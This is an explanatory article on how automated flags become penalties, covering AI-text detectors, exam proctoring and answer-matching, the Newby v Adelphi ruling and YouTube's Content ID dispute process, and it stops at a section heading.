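# Penalties from automated systems: explanation, appeal and human review

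## How an automated flag becomes a penalty

Universities, video platforms, benefit agencies and employers use software to look for cheating, banned content, fraud and misconduct. The software raises a flag when it marks a person, a piece of work or an account as suspect. A penalty is any loss the institution then imposes, such as a failed grade, a suspended payment, a closed channel or a lost job. People who are penalized often cannot find out why, and their chances of getting a mistake corrected depend on what the institution tells them and who reviews the case.

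Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University (ACU) went through most of this process. An AI detector, a program that estimates how much of a text came from a language model, attributed 84% of his essay to AI. He gave the university dozens of pages of evidence that he had written it himself. When he asked for further evidence against him, he received a copy of his own essay, identical to the detector's report but without the highlighting. The university took months to conclude that he had done nothing wrong. Madeleine, a nursing student whom ACU also accused of using AI, waited six months to be cleared. In the meantime, her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. Bergin does not say whether a detector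 score started her case.

### From data to challenge

The path from software to penalty has eight stages, though institutions do not always keep them apart or take them in this order.

| Stage | What happens | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The institution gathers an essay, a benefit claim, a video or a work record | Staff, who choose what to collect |
| Score | A model turns the data into a number | Nobody in the single case; a vendor often holds the model |
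| Threshold | The system compares the score with a cut-off | Vendor or institution, in advance |
| Flag | The system marks the person or item as suspect | Nobody in the single case |
| Decision | The institution finds a breach or drops the case | Staff, unless the rule runs automatically |
| Penalty | The person loses a grade, a payment, an account or work | Staff, unless the rule runs automatically |
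| Notice | The institution tells the person what it decided and how to respond | Staff, or a template message |
| Challenge | The person disputes the result and someone reconsiders it | The institution, an outside body or a court |

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) writes the first half of this path as a formula and includes cheating detection among its examples. A school cannot observe whether a student cheated (y = 1) or did not (y = 0), but it has measured features x, such as the submitted answers. A model uses those features to estimate the probability p̂(x) that y = 1, and the system returns "cheat" if p̂(x) is above a threshold τ. The result can be wrong because the school holds incorrect data about the student or because the model estimates the probability badly. It can also be wrong when the data and the estimate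 are both perfect, because even if 95% of students with similar answers cheated, one in twenty is innocent.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) traces an automated decision back to its commissioning, when managers define the problem, assess the likely effects and buy the product. By the time a lecturer opens a detector's report, other people have decided what counts as a breach, which software to use and often where to set the threshold for a flag.

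ACU used a detector from Turnitin, whose plagiarism software universities had used for years before the company added AI detection in 2023. The detector gave ACU staff a score, shown as a percentage, and some highlighted text. Turnitin warns on its website that the tool may misidentify human writing and that a university should not punish a student on that basis alone. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. However, Bergin obtained emails and documents indicating that ACU regularly relied on the report alone, and the paramedic student's months of waiting seem inconsistent with immediate dismissal. From 17 March 2025 the university switched the tool off, at first as a pilot, which removed the score and the threshold but left the process from the decision onwards in place. ACU's *Turnitin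 AI indicator tool* (2025), the notice to staff, still told lecturers to refer suspected cases, with supporting evidence.

The split between vendor and institution also makes it harder to say who made the decision. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and got none. The case involves the same split between vendor and institution, although a rejected application is not a penalty for wrongdoing. Workday says its software evaluates qualifications and the employer chooses. Montgomery points out that the employer's reviewers see the recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. In June 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead, but that ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

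The outcome of a challenge depends heavily on who hears it. According to FOX 26's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F for allegedly pasting in AI-generated text. FOX 26 does not say that the professor used a detector. The professor who had accused the student rejected his appeal, and so did the department chair. A committee of four deans finally ruled for him because it doubted the reliability and consistency of the evidence. Some disputes reach court. Tan and Cheong's *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* describes a January 2026 case in which a New York court annulled a finding against an Adelphi University student whose essay Turnitin had flagged.

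### Explanation, evidence and justification

A person in this position may ask for an explanation of why the system or the institution reached its result. She may ask for the evidence that would let her check whether the result is true. Or she may ask for a justification, meaning the reasons the result is right under a rule the institution is entitled to apply. People often confuse these, and an institution can supply one while withholding the others.

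The paramedic student had an explanation of sorts, because the detector attributed 84% of his essay to AI and highlighted those parts. But he had no evidence against which to test the figure, since all he had apart from the highlighting was the essay itself. The score did not justify failing him either. ACU's rule forbids unauthorised use of generative AI, and a percentage from a tool that misidentifies some human writing does not establish that he broke it. If staff had instead found a chatbot log showing that he requested and received the essay, the university would have had both evidence and a justification for failing him, even if nobody could explain why the detector gave 84% rather than 60%.

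Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation but cannot verify the score, try other inputs or produce counter-evidence. Stewart identifies opacity as only one of five points at which a challenge can fail. A person may also lack evidence, have nowhere to take it, face a forum with no standards for deciding, or win the challenge without anyone correcting the record.

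Stewart also coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, the challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 cases with full or partial access to evidence and in 1 of 11 with none. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. One researcher did all the coding, and in borderline cases he recorded partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim about the system, so "access" partly measures how good the case already was. The sample also includes published enforcement actions and settlements, which are more likely to be successes. Stewart says the difference is almost certainly due to selection and makes no causal claim, and the conceptual point does not depend on these figures.

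### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the person it affects, and sometimes the institution too, cannot find out why it gave its result. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Cobbe and colleagues extend from the model to the whole process around it. The first is secrecy, when a company or public body conceals its data, model or procedures. The second is lack of technical skill, because most people could not read the code even if they had it. The third is the complexity of learned models, whose mathematics does not match the way people reason. Even an engineer with full access may be unable to explain in ordinary terms why an essay received its score.

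The remedy depends on the source of the opacity. A court can order disclosure, and an independent expert can help someone who cannot read code. Neither remedy does much about complexity. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends using models that people can interpret, though these may be less accurate. Other methods can explain a complex model after the fact. A university that licenses a commercial detector may well face all three sources at once. Cobbe and colleagues add a fourth, unwitting opacity, which arises when nobody thought to record the choices that shaped the process.

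A simple formula is just as opaque as a learned model if nobody discloses it. New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers, without a learned model of the child. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) reports that officials do not disclose the process to families, citing trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game it. In Australia, an applicant could not learn how an automated system calculated rent subsidies because a third party owned the intellectual property. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, averaging annual income to raise debts against welfare recipients.

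Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing how a system works creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, people can change the disclosed features, changing them is worthwhile, and the change improves the score without improving the person's true position. An AI detector probably meets all four. A student who knew which phrases raise the score could edit them out of a chatbot's essay in minutes and be no less guilty. There is a fair case, then, for keeping those features from students, though not from an auditor. Cofone and Strandburg find the trade secrecy argument weak where a public body has paid for a custom-built system and stronger where it buys a product off the shelf. Error rates are what a flagged person most needs to know, and neither concern applies to them, because they don't help anyone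 cheat or reveal how the model works.

### False positives, base rates and thresholds

A false positive is a flag on someone who did nothing wrong. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people or items that a system flags, and the base rate is the share of everyone checked who actually broke the rules. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays, each by a different student, through a detector that catches 80% of cheats and has a false positive rate of 1%.

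| | If 10% cheat | If 1% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats among the 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Honest students | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Cheats with a flag | 800 | 80 |
| Honest students with a flag | 90 | 99 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | about 10% | about 55% |

Both columns use the same detector, but they differ in how many honest students are exposed to its errors for each cheat it can catch. If b is the base rate, s the share of cheats caught and f the false positive rate, the innocent share of those flagged is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]. With these figures, more than half of flagged students are innocent when fewer than about 1.2% of students cheat. A flagged student's chance of being innocent can therefore be far higher than the 1% false positive rate, and nobody can work it out without an estimate of how common cheating is, which universities do not know.

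This calculation depends on the error rate being as high as 1%. Pangram, another maker of AI detectors, reports one false flag in roughly 24,000 documents for its latest model, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*. At that rate, the 9,900 honest students would produce less than one false flag between them, and the base-rate problem would nearly disappear. But this is the company's own figure, and it applies to a given university only if its students' writing resembles the test documents. Repeated submissions also increase each student's risk. A student who submits thirty essays over a degree, each with an independent 1% risk, has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

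The institution can reduce false accusations by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more offenders. With invented but plausible figures, and 1% of the 10,000 students cheating, the exchange looks like this:

| Threshold | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Innocent students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95%, false positive rate 5%) | 95 | 5 | 495 |
| Middle (80%, 1%) | 80 | 20 | 99 |
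| High (60%, 0.2%) | 60 | 40 | about 20 |

Statistics alone cannot determine which setting in the table is correct. Someone has to decide how many missed cheats to accept to avoid one false accusation, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues call the decision an ethical one. It should also depend on what a flag leads to, since a threshold that is tolerable for starting a conversation with a student may be indefensible for failing her. Vendors sometimes make part of the choice themselves. Turnitin stopped showing exact percentages below 20% because of false positives in that range, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

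### The burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed fact, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. If a university bears the burden and must show that cheating is more likely than not, a flag from the detector above would be enough by itself if 10% of students cheat, but not if 1% do.

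An institution can reverse the burden of proof without changing any written rule, by treating a flag as proof until the student disproves it. The ACU students told Bergin that the onus had been on them to show their innocence. This is hard, because drafts and notes make it more likely that the work is honest but cannot rule out the use of a chatbot at some stage. Attack of the Fanboy relays an unverified account from a master's student whose supervisor raised this objection to months of notes and version history. ACU's integrity officers even asked students for their internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said the university has since dropped.

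## Exam-cheating detection

Universities and examination bodies use three kinds of software to look for cheating. AI-text detectors examine finished writing, remote proctoring watches candidates during online exams, and statistical or biometric checks search the results for copied answers and impersonators. Any of these can start a misconduct case, but they differ greatly in what the accused person can check afterwards. She can watch the stretch of video behind a proctoring flag, but an AI-text score gives her nothing to check outside the software.

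### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector takes in a finished piece of writing and returns a score or a label such as "human", "AI" or "mixed". The older detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the detector summarises these probabilities as perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ]

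Here n is the number of words and p(wᵢ | …) is the probability of the i-th word. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to pick probable words, so detectors of this kind treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tested several detectors, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses burstiness, which is how much predictability varies over the text.

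This method can wrongly flag human writing because people also write predictable prose, especially in a second language or a technical field. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts the best-known demonstration. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made the essays look more human. These figures are for 2023 detectors and can't be taken as the error rates of current ones.

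Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) show in *Style as a Confound* that results still depend heavily on the choice of detector. They ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots were in common use. Four detectors that use simple word statistics flagged more than 99% of the manuscripts, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different language models assign, flagged almost none. A rate near 100% probably means that the default threshold does not suit academic prose.

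The detectors also checked the same manuscripts after a professional editor had polished them. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions, while MAGE's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The author and the content had not changed, so both detectors were responding at least partly to style. One of the researchers works for the editing company, which has an interest in this result. The 13 detectors tested do not include the commercial products discussed below.

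Newer commercial detectors are mostly trained classifiers. The developer collects and labels many human and machine texts, and a model learns which patterns separate the two. Pangram reports that it repeatedly trains on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI, to push its false positive rate towards zero. Turnitin describes its current model as a classifier that gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 in the context of the surrounding text. The software labels sentences above a threshold as AI, and the lecturer sees the percentage of sentences with that label. Turnitin acknowledges that individual predictions may not always be explainable feature by feature. A university that wanted to tell a student the reason for her score might therefore be unable to get one, even from the vendor.

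### The limit on any detector

Better software can reduce these errors but cannot remove all of them if people and chatbots sometimes produce the same text. Schnell sets this out with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that half of all essays come from people and half from AI. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a person produces the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI does. The best possible detector knows both and always picks the likelier source. Its average error is

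R = ½ [1 − TV(P_H, P_A)]

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. If TV is 0.98, even the ideal detector gets 1% of essays wrong on average.

It follows that a detector can be certain about an essay only if no human could have written it, which is hard to claim of ordinary prose. But the formula doesn't show that detectors are inaccurate. The overlap may be tiny, and a longer text can help the ideal detector but never hurt it. The size of the overlap has to be measured, and it varies between populations, because a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a scientist working in her second language. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for one standardised graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect results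 with no disadvantage for non-native writers. Those detectors may still do badly on other populations.

### Why a plagiarism match is different

Turnitin's older product, the similarity score, is the percentage of a document that matches text in the company's collection. A lecturer or student can open the matching source and compare the two passages. The student can then argue that the passage is a quotation, a stock phrase or her own earlier work, and anyone can judge whether she is right without knowing how the software found the match.

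No such document exists behind an AI-text score. The highlighting only repeats the result by marking the sentences that scored above the threshold. Running the essay again is not an independent check either. Turnitin changed the design of its English model in October 2026, and a student who resubmits an old essay after an update may get a different percentage. Only instructors and administrators have access to the report, so the student may not see any of this unless an instructor downloads and shares it.

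A Turnitin score of 84% means that, of the sentences the model evaluated, it labelled 84% as AI-written, not that there is an 84% chance the student cheated. The software leaves out lists, tables and references, and it does not process English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose. It evaluates a text of only a few hundred words as a single segment, so Turnitin warns that it may flag a mixture of human and AI writing as entirely AI-written.

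### What independent tests have found

The most favourable evidence comes from tests on text that is certainly human because it predates ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 (news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review) and on matching passages from four language models. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a check on 200 human texts from a public benchmark.

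| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range over six genres | 1,992 | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues, older abstracts | 306 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The percentages are false positive rates. Jabarian and Imas also tested an open-source classifier, RoBERTa, which wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages depending on the genre, so the good results do not apply to every free tool a lecturer might find online.

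A detector that makes no errors on 495 independent passages could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of passages). Epoch's sample has five passages from each author, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. No test of this size can confirm Pangram's own figure of one false flag in 24,000 documents. In their main comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they then used to measure errors. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, while a university would normally use one setting for everything. They report that Pangram's error rates on medium and long passages stayed near zero when they fixed the thresholds in advance, so the choice of threshold is less of a concern for Pangram than for its competitors.

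None of the four tests used student coursework, and none included Turnitin. Turnitin claims a false positive rate below 1% for documents that score above 20%, and says that before each update it checks this rate on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. The sample is large and roughly the right kind of writing, but the company ran the test itself, and outsiders cannot tell how the rate varies between groups of students.

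*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines writing closer to what universities check. The researchers ran GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, GPTZero flagged almost no one, and the researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants. GPTZero gave them free access to its software, but it is hard to see how that could have produced this result. The evidence as a whole suggests that the best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI.

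### Edited text and evasion

The same detectors do much worse at separating permitted help from cheating. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of each abstract in their sample. At the threshold that produced no flags on the 2013–15 originals, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For edited abstracts from 2023–25, the figures were 80% and 49%. The ideas and findings were the original authors' own. A student who wrote an essay and asked a chatbot to smooth the English could get much the same flag as one who asked it to write the whole essay.

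Karr and colleagues call this a proxy for editing that complies with the rules, which seems too strong, because their instructions asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, with at least some changes, and many universities would not allow that. But other researchers have found that detectors flag text after much lighter changes. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that when one language model made only "extremely minor" edits to human texts, Pangram flagged 43% of the results and GPTZero 65%. Both companies have released newer versions since. Turnitin says its detector usually does not flag ordinary spelling and grammar corrections made with Grammarly, a writing assistant, but probably will flag text from Grammarly's generative features. A student may well not know which kind of feature she has used.

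Recent abstracts also show how hard it is to interpret a flag when nobody knows whether AI was used. Among abstracts from 2023–25 that the researchers had not edited, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and only 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, but theologians may instead have used AI more. None of the older abstracts, 74 of which were in theology, were flagged, which gives this explanation some support but cannot settle the matter.

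Students can try to evade detection with a humanizer, which is software that rewrites AI text so that detectors miss it. In the 2025 tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram still detected AI text rewritten by a humanizer called StealthGPT. A year later, Karr and colleagues used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the AI rewrites. The result probably depends on the combination of humanizer and detector version. Epoch AI found that even without a humanizer, detectors missed between 10% and 18% of passages when the language model had five samples of an author's work to imitate. Pangram missed about half of the scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote in this way.

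Detectors therefore pose a greater risk to a student who openly uses AI to tidy her own work than to one who pays for a humanizer. If the rules forbid all AI use, this is only an enforcement problem, since both students have broken them. But many rules now allow some editing, and in those cases the software does not measure whether a student has broken them.

### The case for detection

Universities still have good reasons to want some form of detection. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied made every applicant sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but in the 2025 cycle 56% submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed, with high confidence, as primarily AI-written. The true share is probably higher, since commercial detectors are designed to avoid false flags even if that means missing some cases. In an American survey of 1,057 university teachers, 78% said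 that cheating had increased since AI became widely available, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish article relaying a report in The Times. Honest students lose out if institutions do nothing, particularly where places or grades are limited.

Giving up the software would not end suspicion either. The admissions office in this study used no detector and had no procedure for punishing AI use. Even so, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for many other characteristics. The researchers then asked admissions officers to judge essays. The officers could tell AI writing from human writing better than chance, but GPTZero classified about a third of the essays they suspected as written by humans. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even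 after the researchers adjusted for quality and GPTZero's classification.

An applicant in that position loses marks because of a reader's hunch. She gets no flag, notice or appeal, and nobody knows the error rate until a researcher measures it. The strongest argument for a well-tested detector seems to be that an institution can count its mistakes and limit them in advance. Jabarian and Imas suggest a policy cap, where the institution first decides the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, and then adjusts the threshold to stay below it. They recommend a strict cap in education, even though it means missing more AI text. The cap would work only if the institution calibrated it on its own students' writing, and it would do little for students whose only possible offence was editing.

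### Remote proctoring

Remote proctoring software monitors the candidate through the webcam and microphone, and often records the screen. It may compare the candidate's face with an identity photograph, estimate where the candidate is looking, and detect speech. It usually produces a list of moments that look unusual, sometimes with an overall suspicion score, for staff to review.

The basic weakness of exam-cheating detection is that it flags behaviour that only sometimes accompanies cheating. Honest candidates may look away to think, read questions aloud, or sit in a room where someone else is talking. A disability can affect gaze and movement. A careful cheat may place notes next to the camera and trigger nothing. Because honest candidates greatly outnumber cheats in most exams, wrongly flagging even a modest share of them can fill the list with people who did nothing wrong.

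A recording gives the candidate a better way to answer an accusation than an AI-text score does. A reviewer can watch the clip and see, for example, a child come into the room, and the candidate can offer an explanation that fits the footage. This protection depends on the institution keeping the video, showing it to the candidate, and having someone watch it before imposing a penalty. Recording also intrudes on privacy in a way that a text detector does not, and the EU's AI Act treats software that monitors students during tests as high-risk.

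### Statistical and biometric checks

Investigators using statistical checks look for wrong answers that two candidates share, because shared correct answers may only mean that both know the subject. Suppose two candidates both got the same 20 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question had three wrong options. If each candidate chose among the wrong options at random, they would match on about 7 of the 20 on average, and the probability of matching on 18 or more would be about 1 in 4.4 million.

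Such a match looks conclusive for two candidates who sat next to each other and whom an invigilator already suspected. It is much weaker evidence if a computer found the pair by comparing every candidate with every other. An exam with 2,000 candidates contains 1,999,000 pairs, so if every pair had 20 such questions, chance alone would produce about 0.5 matching pairs on average.

The assumption of random guessing matters even more, because good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers. If 60% of the people who get a question wrong choose one option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two people who independently get it wrong will choose the same option with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. The chance of 18 or more matches rises to about 1 in 40,000, and the same exam would produce roughly 49 pairs with that many matches without any copying. Candidates who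 had the same teacher may share mistakes even more often. Even when one candidate did copy from the other, the matches don't show which one.

Biometric checks detect impersonation by comparing a recording of a voice, a face or a typing rhythm with a reference sample and calculating a similarity score. Background noise, a poor microphone or a cold can lower a genuine candidate's score. If someone attached the wrong recording to a candidate's name, even an accurate comparison will wrongly implicate her. She can expose that error by listening to the recording, if the testing company has kept it and lets her hear it. To challenge an answer-matching result, a candidate needs both sets of answers and the assumptions behind the calculation, so that an expert can repeat it.

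### Newby v. Adelphi

Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, shows what can happen when an institution relies on a score that nobody can check. Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi in August 2024 on a support programme that provides tutors. On 7 November he submitted a history essay, with help from one of them. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero after Turnitin returned a score of 100%. According to Dagens PS, Newby understood from Oelze that this meant a 100% probability that AI had written the essay. Newsday, citing the lawsuit, reports that the essay was also deemed "too advanced" for a first-year student.

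Oelze and Newby met on 20 November. According to the judgment in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Oelze asked whether Newby had written the essay with Grammarly, and Newby denied it. Oelze reported him the same day, noting that Newby admitted some use of Grammarly but denied that AI had produced the text. Newby sent written objections with results from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

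On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the academic integrity officer, told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register. Oelze then wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to make its own decision, but that the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed on 5 December. Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

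Adelphi University called the outcome "nondisciplinary", although a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). The label mattered because Adelphi's conduct code promised students an adviser of their choice and a meaningful hearing, and the university argued in court that only its separate academic integrity code applied.

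Newby sued in July 2025 in the Supreme Court of Nassau County, a state trial court. On 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and the refusal of the appeal, and ordered Adelphi to expunge his record. She found that Oelze's email had undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended, so the decisions were "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She also found that the conduct code did apply, that Newby had not had an adviser, and that Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. Lacombe had also issued the original decision and handled the appeal, which in her view made the right to appeal meaningless.

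Marber did not find that Newby had not used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court did. She also did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or on whether a university may use a detector. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline and consider only whether they acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow their own rules. A university with a fairer procedure could have reached the same finding on the same score, and a court might have upheld it. Other courts do not have to follow a trial court's decision.

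Marber's view that Oelze's email undermined the substance of the case is open to dispute. In the email, Oelze mainly expressed surprise at the procedure and advised Newby to repeat his denial, but did not clearly withdraw the accusation. The objection to Lacombe's double role seems easier to defend, even though he referred to a group of faculty. The law firm LCW draws the same lesson in its summary, that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

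Adelphi should have addressed the two contrary results, although they were weak evidence of innocence. Detectors often disagree because one misses AI text that another catches. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero classed 108 as human. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero classed only 10 as AI. A clean result from a second detector may therefore just mean that it is less sensitive. Adelphi could have argued this, but it could not reasonably treat one program's output as sufficient proof and ignore the others.

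Newby won fourteen months after receiving the zero. Dagens PS puts his family's legal costs at more than $100,000, which few students could afford. He told The Times that the university had refused his repeated requests to see the evidence. The students at Australian Catholic University described earlier also waited months and felt they had to prove their innocence, but their cases ended within the university.

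### Answering an accusation

The finished text cannot settle who wrote it, so an accused student has to bring other evidence. Schnell explains why such evidence helps by comparing detection with the Turing test, in which an examiner questions an unseen respondent to judge whether it is a machine. The examiner can follow up an evasive answer, while a detector can only analyze the text it is given. Drafts, notes, version history and an oral examination all add information that even a better detector could not supply. Karr and colleagues recommend weighing them together with any AI use the student has disclosed.

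Version history, a word processor's record of changes to a document, is probably the most useful of these. It can show an argument taking shape over days, with false starts and corrections. A determined cheat can fake it by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay, which takes effort but little skill. Oral questioning tests whether the student understands what she submitted, and it will often expose someone who has not read her own essay. But a student can understand a text that AI wrote, and an honest student may freeze, especially if she has a condition that makes such meetings difficult. The examiner should therefore ask about choices and sources, and should not treat nervousness as an admission.

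Missing evidence is harder to interpret, because its weight depends on whether students were told to keep their drafts. As an invented example, suppose that after a flag and a first look at the essay, staff think guilt and innocence equally likely, and that 80% of honest students can produce a convincing version history while 20% of cheats can fake one. A student who produces it is then guilty with probability 20%, and one who cannot is guilty with probability 80%. Now suppose that nobody told students to keep their drafts, so only 40% of honest students and 10% of cheats can produce a history. Producing one still lowers the probability of guilt to 20%, but failing to produce one raises it only to 60%. To avoid punishing students for having deleted a file, a university should count missing drafts against them only if, before the work began, it asked everyone to keep their drafts.

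University guidance now tends to make the institution responsible for establishing misconduct. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct, and that they should consider whether the task, the discipline or the student's usual style tends towards formulaic prose. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* goes further, stating that a score cannot meet the balance of probabilities, the standard most Canadian universities apply. According to Dagens PS, Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins have barred teachers from using AI detectors as evidence in accusations against students.

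These policies allow lecturers to treat a detector's score as a reason to look more closely, but it is hard to treat it as only that after seeing it. A lecturer who opens a meeting by asking how the student wrote the essay can still learn something from the reply. If he opens by asking her to explain a score of 100%, she has to rebut a figure that neither of them can check.

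## Enforcement on video and social platforms

YouTube receives so many uploads that people often lose a video or its income before anyone has reviewed the case. It runs two separate systems. Content ID, its copyright system, compares uploads with works that rightsholders have registered, and a match usually costs the uploader advertising revenue. The other enforces the Community Guidelines, which cover spam, harassment, child safety and similar matters, and a creator who breaks them can lose a whole channel.

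### From a copyright match to a lawsuit

A rightsholder such as a record label gives YouTube a reference file, a copy of the song or film, and states where it owns the rights. YouTube's software turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or images, and compares uploads with the stored fingerprints. The rightsholder also chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, track their audience, or monetise them, which means collecting the advertising revenue. When the software finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the chosen policy.

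According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, the policy rightsholders most often choose for music is to monetise the video, and a claim usually affects the video but not the channel. Whatever policy the rightsholder chooses, YouTube blocks any Short (a vertical video) of one to three minutes while a claim on it is active.

A match shows only that the upload contains the registered work. The uploader may have a licence, the copyright may have expired, or the law may permit the use. American fair use doctrine, for instance, allows some copying for criticism and parody. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) notes that filters such as Content ID are supposed to account for these exceptions but often fail. A fingerprint alone seems unable to account for them, since a critic and a pirate may use the same thirty seconds of film. An uploader can check a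 match by comparing the two works, much as a student can check a plagiarism match, but someone still has to judge whether the use was lawful.

The uploader can challenge the claim, and the challenge goes first to the company that made it.

| Step | Who acts next | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The software, under the rightsholder's policy | The rightsholder collects the revenue, or YouTube blocks the video |
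| Dispute | The claimant, within 30 days | The claimant releases the claim, lets it lapse, upholds it or requests removal |
| Appeal | The claimant, within 7 days | The claimant releases the claim, lets it lapse or requests removal |
| Removal request | YouTube | YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike |
| Counter-notification | The claimant | YouTube restores the video unless the claimant sues |

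During the dispute and appeal, YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue and later pays it to whoever wins. If the claimant maintains its claim after the appeal, it must file a removal request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US online copyright law. The uploader can respond with a counter-notification, a formal statement that the removal was a mistake. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* explains that the law then requires YouTube to restore the video unless the rightsholder files a lawsuit.

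Under Content ID's standard process, the accuser decides both the dispute and the appeal. Something similar happened at the University of Houston-Downtown, where the professor who had accused a student also rejected his first appeal. An uploader who keeps contesting a claim also takes on more risk at each step, because a claim that cost her only some revenue can become a removal and a strike, so some people with a good case probably give up.

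YouTube has also made it easier to replace a claimed song. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now swap the song for one of four AI-made instrumentals. This clears the claim quickly but does not help creators who had the right to use the original song.

### What the dispute figures show

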